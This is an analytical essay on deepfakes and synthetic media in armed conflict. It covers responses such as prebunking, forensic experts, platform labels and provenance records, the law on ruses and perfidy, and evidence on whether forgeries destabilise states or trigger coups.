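No known trial has measured how well any response to synthetic media works in a country at war. The evidence comes from peacetime research, practitioners' accounts of their own work, and a few cases such as the forged Ukrainian surrender, in which several responses operated at the same time.

### Warning people in advance

In March 2022, Ukraine warned people about a specific message they should disbelieve. Before the invasion, the US government had also released intelligence about Russia's plans, amid reports that Moscow might produce a graphic fake video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* that the releases arguably worked. No such video played a major part in the invasion, but it is not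 publicly known whether the US releases are the reason. Specific warnings like these work only if officials can predict the forgery and the public believes the officials.

General prebunking teaches people how manipulation works without naming a particular lie. In inoculation games, for example, players see small doses of disinformation so that they recognise the same tricks later. Mohamed cites research in which such training worked across political ideologies. That would be valuable in Sudan, where loyalty seems to shape what people believe. But critics of the games found that players became more sceptical in general rather than better at telling truth from falsehood.

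Training can appear to work when it has only made people more sceptical of all recordings. Suppose it raises the share of fakes that people reject from 60% to 75%, and the share of authentic recordings they reject from 20% to 35%. A study that tested only fakes would report a benefit and miss the increase in authentic recordings rejected. This is a serious concern in Sudan, where many people already doubted Hemedti's authentic videos. Mohamed acknowledges that prebunking could deepen this scepticism and advises caution. Training that also used authentic recordings might reduce the risk, but there is no known test of this in Sudan.

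### The case for public resilience in Sudan

Mohamed nevertheless argues that Sudan should strengthen the public's resilience before investing in measures aimed at AI. Most falsehoods in Sudan are text or recycled footage, so a measure that works against any kind of falsehood will do more good than one limited to deepfakes. Mohamed rates the feasibility of technical measures as low because they need expertise that Sudan lacks and still have security flaws.

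Regulation also gets a low rating, because it needs political will and platforms spend little of their safety budgets on poorer regions. Sudan's existing laws are also dangerous. The cybercrime law punishes false information intended to "diminish the prestige of the state" with four years in prison, flogging or both. A government could easily use this law against someone who posts an authentic video of its soldiers.

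The remaining responses are fact-checking, media literacy and tiplines. Mohamed recommends long-term funding for organisations such as Beam Reports, and broadcasting their corrections on radio and television because rumours also spread offline. A correction should explain why an item is fake, not just label it. Even then, research that Mohamed cites found that debunking changed the minds of people who believed a story weakly or moderately, but not of those who believed it strongly. Beam Reports also finds it hard to correct people's memory of a picture they have already seen.

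A tipline is an account to which people can forward a suspicious message and get back any existing fact-check. It is useful on WhatsApp because fact-checkers can't see what circulates in private groups. Mohamed takes as a model a chatbot that WhatsApp set up with Brazil's election authority. But a tipline can't answer until somebody has checked the message, so if a cloned voice ordered a neighbourhood to evacuate, the first people to forward it would get no answer.

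Mohamed's explanation of the problem is also a reason to doubt these remedies. If people judge recordings by their politics, they will judge fact-checkers the same way. The order of priorities still seems right as long as synthetic media remains a small share of the falsehoods that Sudanese people see.

### Experts on call

Since March 2023, local fact-checkers who need forensic help with difficult files have been able to send them to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which examined the long speech attributed to Captain Traoré. Specialists in media forensics run their own tools, interpret the results and send back an assessment. About a third of the cases involve somebody dismissing evidence as fake or insisting that nobody can know whether it is real, according to WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026).

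The specialists are most useful when a detection tool is wrong. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that was used as evidence against protesters. The edits that triggered it were blurring and a red circle, which the specialists recognised as ordinary editing.

In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist used speech rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales was authentic. Wojciak and anlen (2025) describe both cases in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* and conclude that proving authenticity is much harder than finding signs of AI.

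War footage is especially difficult to analyze. The specialists received a clip of an Israeli strike on a Tehran street that had been filmed off a monitor playing security camera footage, so the original file's data was gone. Many detectors look for flaws in faces, which makes them useless for explosions. Experts who didn't know Khmer or Libyan Arabic had to rely on tools that weren't trained on those languages. The service has expanded to Brazil for the 2026 election, but WITNESS says in *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, that adding members depends on resources. Wojciak and anlen do not report how long the analyses took or whether the public accepted them.

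### Labels and removals

Platforms can reach far more people than fact-checkers can, but their procedures can fail during a war, as one well-documented case shows. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's software did not send it to a human reviewer. The software queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never checked it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reconstructs these events in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

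Meta automatically applies its basic AI label only to still images whose metadata reveals the use of AI. For video and audio, the label mostly depends on users declaring that they used AI, which someone trying to deceive people won't do. Only Meta's policy staff can apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label. They examined the Haifa video after the Board had chosen the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter.

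The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the stronger label, but agreed that the video did not pose the risk of imminent violence or physical harm required for removal. The video came down after the Board asked who ran the page. Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for inauthenticity and engagement abuse, which also took down the page. Investigating accounts can therefore get a video removed even when nobody can tell whether it is fake.

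No known wartime study measures whether labels change what viewers believe. Nasu doubts that removing deepfakes changes beliefs and warns that removal may draw more attention to the deepfakes.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lets the source of a recording vouch for it, so checkers do not have to look for flaws. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes how it works.

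Suppose a defence ministry wants to publish a video of its army chief denying that there is a ceasefire. The ministry's software computes a hash of the video, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. It puts the hash in a manifest, along with a record of the video's origin and edits, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the ministry should have. A certificate from a trusted authority links the matching public key to the ministry. The ministry then publishes the video and manifest together, ideally on a website that journalists and soldiers already know.

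A journalist who downloads the video can check it with two tests:

1. The software computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the manifest. A match means that the file has not changed since the ministry signed it.
2. The software uses the public key to verify the signature, and confirms that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts. This shows whose key signed the manifest.

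A statement that passes both tests can still be false or coerced. Myanmar's military government could have signed the detained minister's confession, and the record would have been valid. Someone who steals the key can also sign forgeries. During a coup, soldiers who seized the state broadcaster might also seize its key, and viewers might trust their announcement until the authority revoked the certificate.

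A missing record is usually weak evidence that a clip is fake, because a screen recording or a platform's re-encoding can remove the record. If 5% of authentic war clips reached viewers with an intact record and no fakes had one, a missing record would raise a 20% chance that a clip is fake to only about 21%. A missing record is more informative if the ministry signs every statement and the viewer has checked its official website. But a soldier who receives a copy on WhatsApp during a communications blackout can't check the website.

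Some generators also embed an invisible watermark in the picture itself. It survives ordinary editing better than a manifest, but Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that reduced detection of three leading kinds of watermark to below 50%. Companies also use the available tools inconsistently. The Oversight Board expressed concern about reports that Meta properly labels only part of the output of its own AI tools.

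If the record of a video's origin identifies the person who filmed an execution in El Fasher, it could lead the killers to that person. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues therefore recommend standards that trace a file's origin without compromising users' privacy and safety. Even a record that identifies only the camera or app may be dangerous if somebody seizes the phone. If courts or newsrooms required such records, they would exclude some of the people with the strongest reasons to stay anonymous.

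Commanders may have to act on footage before anyone can settle whether it is authentic. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that commanders require a 95% probability of authenticity before responding with force in a populated area, 85% in an uninhabited one, and 70% for reversible measures without force. If the probability is too low, their procedure sensibly returns "defer" rather than "fake". The percentages are proposed defaults, and the calculation also depends on how likely the footage seemed to be authentic before the checks.

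### Ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse is lawful if it is not perfidious and does not break another specific rule, such as the one against improper use of enemy uniforms (Price, 2020).

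Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is the classic example. If soldiers learned that a white flag might be a trick, they would shoot at people who really were surrendering.

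The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty and dispute how much harm its prohibition covers, according to the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*. The United States does not accept that the prohibition extends to capture. The treaty covers wars between states, but the wars in Sudan and Myanmar are mainly internal. Richard Jackson finds substantial support for applying a rule against perfidy in internal wars too, particularly to the misuse of protected emblems and statuses.

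### Three forgeries

Authors disagree about a deepfake in which a commander orders his own troops to surrender. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) says that a forged order to surrender or withdraw "clearly constitutes perfidy" because it invokes the protection owed to soldiers who have stopped fighting, but elsewhere treats a forged order to retreat as lawful. Lisa Cohen's *The new era of disinformation wars*, on Völkerrechtsblog, also says a forged retreat order is probably a lawful ruse. It cites the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, which lists bogus orders from an enemy commander among permitted ruses.

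A forged surrender order is harder to classify than a forged retreat order, because soldiers who obey it expect the enemy to spare them. The forgery deceives them about what their commander wants, but they are right that the law protects soldiers who surrender. The enemy does not betray that belief if it takes them prisoner and treats them lawfully, so the ruse interpretation seems stronger. The case for perfidy would be much stronger if the forger planned to shoot the soldiers as they came forward, and killing them would be a crime in any event. The forged Zelensky surrender is not known to have led to anyone's death, injury or capture, so on the available evidence it did not violate Article 37 under either interpretation.

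A forged ceasefire used for an ambush is a much clearer case. Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett, in the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), imagine a commander who receives a forged video in which his own chief of defence staff says the enemy has agreed to surrender and tells the troops to stand down. Enemy soldiers approach as if to surrender, then attack. This is perfidy because the defenders held their fire out of respect for the law on surrender. The forgery in the previous example also showed the victims' own commander, so the verdict depends on what the message leads them to believe, not on whose face it uses. A false ceasefire that only gave an army time to move supplies would fall outside Article 37 if it led to no killing, injury or capture. The US view may be stricter, since *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, describes falsely announcing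 an armistice to the enemy as treacherous.

A forged atrocity video usually isn't perfidy, because it doesn't invite the enemy to rely on legal protection. Other rules may prohibit it. Armies must take constant care to spare civilians in their operations, and they may not use violence or threats of violence mainly to spread terror. It is unclear how far these rules apply to a video. Jensen and Crockett think a fake warning of an imminent nuclear attack might violate both. Cohen concludes that a similar fake would be legal under current rules if it caused panic but no foreseeable injury, and considers this a gap in the law.

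Criminal law may matter more if the video is meant to provoke revenge. Someone who deliberately uses a fake video of a massacre to induce attacks on civilians could be guilty of inducing a war crime, as Akkuş notes, if somebody then commits or attempts that crime. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime even if no genocide follows. But a prosecutor would first have to identify who made or spread the video, which investigators have failed to do in most of the cases from Sudan and Ukraine.

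### Reform and resistance

In the most direct proposal, Jensen and Crockett suggest that a treaty or customary law could ban publicly available deepfakes in armed conflict. Akkuş drafts an amendment that would add deliberately deceptive digital messages about a party's military intentions to a treaty's examples of perfidy. As written, the amendment would cover a faked video of troop movements, which Akkuş's article elsewhere compares to lawful camouflage. It would also conflict with the same treaty's permission for misinformation.

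In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023) proposes a narrower change, which is to prohibit attempted perfidy. Under this rule, an army that forged a ceasefire to set up an ambush could be guilty even if the enemy recognised the fake and nobody was hurt. The rule would address the deception that most endangers real surrenders without restricting ordinary ruses.

States have several reasons to resist a ban on deepfakes. Deepfakes could help them mislead an enemy cheaply, and they may not trust rivals to obey a ban because it is hard to prove who made a forgery. Armies also value ruses. Nasu recounts that in May 2021 Israel reportedly used false information about a ground advance into Gaza to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels, which it then attacked. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, the International Committee of the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban on perfidy when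 states negotiated the 1977 protocol. Akkuş found no sign of talks about a ban on deepfakes.

Byman and colleagues expect even democracies to want to use deepfakes, and propose a code of conduct for using them. They also suggest that the United States create a "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which officials from several agencies would weigh the benefits of a proposed deepfake against its risks, including damage to public trust. The proposal is modeled on the process the US government uses to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. A Deepfakes Equities Process could stop an agency from releasing a reckless forgery, but it would not bind any other state.

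## What the cases show about the risk of destabilisation

How much damage deepfakes do partly determines whether states have good reason to restrict them. "Destabilisation" is a vague word for that damage, and it is easier to test as a list of observable outcomes: a coup attempt, a mutiny, mass violence, military escalation, or a state's loss of credibility. Loss of credibility is the hardest to measure, but it would show in behaviour, for example if residents ignored a genuine evacuation order because they suspected it was fake. View counts and frightening rumours do not count as destabilisation unless they lead to one of these outcomes.

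Conditions that predate synthetic media explain much of the risk of a coup. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that the military's existing influence in government is the best predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the past five years raised the predicted risk by about ten percentage points. African Arguments' *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix* counts 222 successful and attempted coups in Africa between 1960 and 2024, most of them before anyone could make a deepfake. Synthetic media could still add to a risk that is already high.

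### Two forecasts and their record

In January 2023, Byman and colleagues listed ways states and rebels might use deepfakes in a conflict. They added that deepfakes would often fail and would "rarely be magic policy bullets". In the table, "observed" means the predicted effect occurred at least once, and "attempted" means somebody made a fake of this kind but it had no known effect.

| Prediction | Closest case | Record |
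|---|---|---|
| Soldiers obey false orders | Zelensky's forged surrender, 2022 | Attempted |
| Soldiers ignore genuine orders as possible fakes | None known | Not observed |
| People can't tell what is real | Hemedti's authentic recordings, 2023 | Observed |
| Defenders flee after seeing a faked enemy flag | Russian flag videos, 2026 | Attempted |
| A fake justifies a war or an uprising | The Danilov clip, 2024 | Attempted |
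| An army's leaders turn on each other | Zaluzhny's forged appeal, 2023 | Attempted |
| Fighters lose popular support | Burhan's forged order, 2024 | Attempted |
| Social divisions deepen | Fakes about India, 2025 | Attempted |
| Allies fall out | Clips of weeping Ukrainian conscripts, 2025 | Attempted |
| Leaders lose credibility | Two Ukrainian members of parliament, 2026 | Attempted |

Confusion is the one effect that clearly occurred, and it did not require a deepfake. Byman and colleagues themselves cited the Gabonese address and the Burmese confession as possible deepfakes, but both videos were almost certainly or probably authentic.

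Byman and colleagues imagined that footage of enemy soldiers raising a flag in a captured city might persuade the defenders to flee. Russian sources did alter such footage, but there is no sign that any Ukrainian defenders left because of it. If the videos deceived anyone important, it was probably the Russian command. That fits better with another warning in the same paper, that authoritarian governments lack honest feedback and could end up in an "AI-fueled spiral of delusion". The warning concerned biased algorithms and foreign rivals who might add bad information, whereas in the Russian army the bad information seems to have come from subordinates.

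Russia also tried to divide Ukraine's allies without AI-altered videos like those of the weeping conscripts. According to an account by Putin's aide, cited by ISW, Putin stressed the capture of Kostiantynivka to President Trump in July 2026 and claimed that Ukraine's European partners had a false picture of the front. He was asking one of Ukraine's allies to distrust the others.

In India, the fakes also had domestic targets. BOOM's *The X accounts distorting India's reality online through AI-powered fakes* describes an influence operation that tried to exploit religious and caste divisions and raise tensions in the border areas of Manipur and Ladakh. The government pressed X to withhold the accounts in India. No outbreak of violence has been traced to the fakes.

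In September 2024, Vazquez Llorente and colleagues wrote that advances over the next two to three years "could have notable implications for global security and stability". That period runs until September 2027, so any assessment of this forecast is provisional.

| Prediction | Closest case | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to a conflict dismiss authentic evidence as fake | Killings in El Fasher, 2025 | Observed |
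| False victories mislead military leaders | Russian flag videos, 2026 | Attempted, effect alleged |
| Impostors deceive people in video calls | The false Poroshenko | Observed before the forecast |
| Simulated attacks cause panic | Invented strikes in the war with Iran, 2026 | Attempted |
| Forged mediators or ceasefire violations derail peace talks | None known | Not observed |
| Impostors extract secrets from negotiators | None known | Not observed |

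The forecast correctly anticipated much of what people would attempt, but its larger claim about security remains unproven. One of the few measured effects of a simulated attack came in peacetime. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues note that an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly unsettled the American stock market in May 2023. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the invented strikes on Tehran, Dubai or Jerusalem.

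### Why coups turn on expectations

A false message could in principle decide a coup, because a coup depends heavily on what a few people believe during a few hours. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, including seven in Ghana that he examined through interviews. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his theory, which treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing. Officers don't want to be on the losing side or start a civil war, so they join the side they expect to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

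This is why coup plotters target television stations. Singh explains in a radio interview, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that they seize the main broadcaster, shut down the others and announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but it becomes true if enough commanders believe it and offer their support. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

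Bluffs of this kind have worked without AI, and governments can use them too. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread false reports that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. Orbach recounts that the plotters lost confidence in their troops and cancelled the attack on parliament.

Singh also thinks it matters who speaks. A general who shows his face will suffer if the coup fails, so viewers infer that he expects it to succeed. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, which Singh considered a mistake. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos defeated a coup by opposing it on television in his military uniform.

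A deepfake can show a general's face without the general taking any risk. The forged appeal attributed to Zaluzhny seemed to show Ukraine's most senior soldier committing himself to a march on Kyiv, but the real general remained free to contradict it. Once officers know that anyone can fake a video of a general, they can infer much less about his intentions from seeing him in one.

The channel also matters because a national broadcast creates common knowledge, meaning each officer knows that the others have heard it and that they know he has. Singh said in 2016 that Twitter was good at spreading information but spread it privately, and that its role in coups was still unclear. An officer who receives a forged announcement on WhatsApp may believe it without knowing whether the next battalion has seen it. A forgery aired on a hijacked station avoids this problem. The false emergency address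 by Putin in 2023 reached its audience through ordinary television and radio.

Orbach thinks Singh overstates the power of a broadcast. The Turkish plotters seized a major station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through a phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, and that beliefs can matter more than Singh allows. In July 1944, for instance, German officers began to desert the plot against Hitler once the radio announced that he was alive. Orbach concludes that neither side in a modern coup can silence the other, so each will try to make the other's news look fake. Since he published that in 2017, deepfakes have given plotters a convenient way to do this.

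Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, models coups as a coordination problem among elites. In this model, influence comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and a large crowd without them adds nothing. If that is right, the Abidjan rumour's millions of views barely affected its chance of causing a coup, and a few phone calls to battalion commanders using cloned voices would have been more dangerous.

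### How common fakes change a soldier's decision

An illustrative calculation shows how fakes could affect such a bluff. Suppose a soldier joins a coup only if he thinks its chance of success exceeds 0.6. Before he hears anything, he puts the chance at 0.3. If the coup is succeeding, its leaders get a statement on the air with probability 0.8. If it is failing, somebody puts out a convincing fake statement with probability *f*. After hearing a broadcast, the soldier should put the chance of success at

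(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *f*).

If convincing fakes are rare and *f* is 0.05, the result is 0.24 / 0.275, or about 0.87, and he joins. If *f* is 0.5, the result is 0.24 / 0.59, or about 0.41, and he stays in his barracks. The broadcast stops persuading him once *f* passes about 0.23.

Common fakes also reduce the number of soldiers a broadcast can win over. When fakes are rare, a broadcast persuades anyone whose initial estimate of the coup's chance of success is above about 0.09. When *f* is 0.5, it persuades only those who start above about 0.48, and those above 0.6 would have joined anyway. A broadcast's effect therefore depends heavily on the soldier's starting estimate. Capozza puts the historical success rate of coups near one-half. A soldier who started at 0.5 would end at about 0.62 even when fakes were common, which is barely enough to join.

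So far this sounds reassuring for governments, but the same doubt weakens their own messages. Suppose gunfire and rumours have raised a soldier's estimate to 0.75, and then the president appears on television to say that the coup has failed. If it really has failed, the president manages to appear with probability 0.8. If it is succeeding, loyal officials hide his capture by putting out a convincing fake with probability *f*. The soldier's new estimate is

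(0.75 × *f*) / (0.75 × *f* + 0.25 × 0.8).

With *f* at 0.05, the soldier's estimate falls to about 0.16 and he stays loyal. With *f* at 0.5, it falls only to about 0.65, and he joins the coup even though the president on the screen is genuine.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things. Failing coups also produce genuine broadcasts, as in Gabon in 2019 and Benin in 2025, so even without fakes, a broadcast should persuade a careful soldier less than the first calculation implies. A fake that persuades enough soldiers can turn a failing coup into a successful one. A soldier who recognises the fake might still join because he expects the others to believe it.

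The calculation also assumes that soldiers know how common fakes are. The worst case is probably one in which forgers have become skilled and soldiers haven't noticed, because the soldiers would then react to a fake as though *f* were still 0.05. Byman and colleagues suggest confirming orders through a separate channel, for example with verification codes. If forgers could not obtain the codes, a confirmed message would be as informative as a broadcast was when fakes were rare.

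### Four routes to harm

Fakes can also harm a state when nobody is planning a coup. For each route, the table shows how strong the evidence is that the deception or doubt occurs, and how strong the evidence is that it has destabilised a state.

| Route | Closest evidence | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that it destabilised a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deception | Foreign volunteers deceived in a video call | Moderate | None |
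| False evidence reaching decision-makers | Reported dismissals over flag videos | Moderate | Weak |
| Slow loss of belief | About half of surveyed viewers not convinced by Hemedti's recordings | Moderate | Weak |
| Denial of atrocities | Disputes over El Fasher and Minab | Strong | None |

A sudden deception needs to go unchecked for only a short time, so forensic help may come too late. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues report that the specialists on call for WITNESS took four to six hours on average to analyse a file. A noisy recording from Nigeria took an extra ten days because one team had to retrain its models. By comparison, loyal troops in Gabon defeated the 2019 mutineers within hours. A general could correct Trump about the burning aircraft carrier, but a soldier at a remote post during a blackout might have nobody to ask.

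False evidence inside an organisation may be more dangerous because it reaches people who can order an attack. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reports that officers told Putin in mid-October 2026 that they had captured Dobropillia, but that Ukrainian troops still held positions there almost three weeks later. The Defence Ministry published its video of soldiers with flags in the ruins after the officers' report. A false claim reached the head of state, but this order of events gives no reason to think that the video deceived him.

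The analyst Rob Lee reported that a regiment commander lost his post for showing superiors altered videos, which is better evidence that AI material entered the chain of command. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the regiment belonged to the main formation responsible for encircling Ukraine's fortified cities in Donetsk from the south-west, so false reports from it could have affected an important operation. Rydman relays an allegation that soldiers died because of such reports. If confirmed, this would be the most serious harm in any of the cases.

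The gradual loss of belief can't be traced to a single victim or date. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues borrow the term "reality apathy" for its end point, when people stop trying to separate true from false. They also report that groups documenting abuses told WITNESS, in consultations on several continents, that they now have to prove their genuine footage is not fabricated, which takes time and money. In Sudan, the survey on Hemedti shows widespread doubt about authentic recordings, but not how much of that doubt came from AI. There is no known case in which people ignored a genuine evacuation order or ceasefire announcement because they thought AI had made it.

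Denial of atrocities is the best-documented route to destabilisation, in the sense that people clearly do it. Parties to the war in Sudan have denied atrocities there, and people who had nothing to do with the strike on Minab have denied that one. Denial is likely to harm victims and later trials. It could also destabilise a country, for example by reducing outside pressure so that the killing goes on longer, but nobody has tested this.

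### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They write that false material was already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of very active people consumes most of it because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. The paper argues that more supply will not create more demand, and that people's attention is limited.

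They make a similar argument about quality, noting that Photoshop made convincing forgeries possible decades ago, but many propagandists didn't bother with them because a crude picture that suits its audience works well enough. Reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. They also doubt that the liar's dividend depends on technology, because they think a denial works mainly if people already trust the person who makes it.

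The cases support much of this. Recycled footage was enough to convince people abroad that soldiers had taken power in Côte d'Ivoire. In May 2025, a rumour that began as a text message led many Indians to hear that a coup was under way in Pakistan. Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*, a Pakistani outlet's summary of the American newspaper's investigation, says that India's state broadcaster sent the message to a journalist just after midnight on 9 May. The journalist posted it on X, and major television networks broadcast it. Indian television also defamed a 47-year-old religious teacher killed by Pakistani shelling, without using a deepfake. Global Voices covers his case under the heading "When a teacher became a 'terrorist'".

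The clearest example of a forged statement followed by an international crisis did not involve AI. In 2017, hackers spread invented quotations from Qatar's emir, and several Gulf states then began a confrontation with the country. Byman and colleagues list the episode among pretexts for conflict, and a government looking for a pretext does not need a good forgery.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that synthetic media did not have the large effects others had predicted on the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Elections are an imperfect guide to wars, however, because voters usually have weeks to hear a correction before they vote.

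### What the sceptics leave open

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies and that the effects might be worse elsewhere. Two of their assumptions fit wartime poorly. They see no sign of unmet demand for false material, but demand can jump within a day, as it did for images of Sudan when El Fasher fell. They also expect most people to be safe because they follow mainstream news, but this protection fails when mainstream channels broadcast the rumour, as in India, or when the war has closed most of them, as in Sudan.

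The figures describe average consumption across a whole population, which is the right measure for an election. A coup may depend on a dozen officers, so a population average is the wrong measure for it.

Fake video has also become much easier to make since the sceptics wrote. By the summer of 2026, ISW was counting dozens of suspected fake flag videos, and it reports that altered footage increasingly gets past commercial detection software, although visible flaws remain. A Burkinabe teenager's video of an invented coup in Paris reached 12 million views. Generating footage can now be as easy as recycling it, which removes the sceptics' argument that forgers would rather recycle. It doesn't answer their point about demand, however. The flag videos spread because Russian officials and bloggers wanted to show progress.

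Forgers can also imitate voices familiar to a particular audience. During the 2026 war with Iran, clips circulated in which three well-known Indian journalists, Palki Sharma, Shiv Aroor and Ravish Kumar, seemed to praise Pakistan's diplomacy. The Quint found that all the clips were AI-generated. The picture in Kumar's clip came from a real November 2025 video about elections in the state of Bihar. It is unknown how many Indians believed the clips, and imitations still have flaws, such as the mispronounced Urdu in the forged Pakistani admission. But using a trusted journalist's voice helps a forger spread a clip, because people may share it for the sake of the speaker.

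The argument about live impersonation is the most worrying but has the least recent evidence behind it. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues expected forgers to imitate people who are not public figures, in real time and out of public view. The clearest wartime example is still the video call with the false Poroshenko, which took place before their forecast. A forger who called a lieutenant guarding a bridge and imitated a colonel he knew, including the colonel's dialect, would not need millions of viewers or a receptive public. Unlike someone using recycled footage, the forger could answer the lieutenant's questions, and the call might leave no recording for a fact-checker to find.
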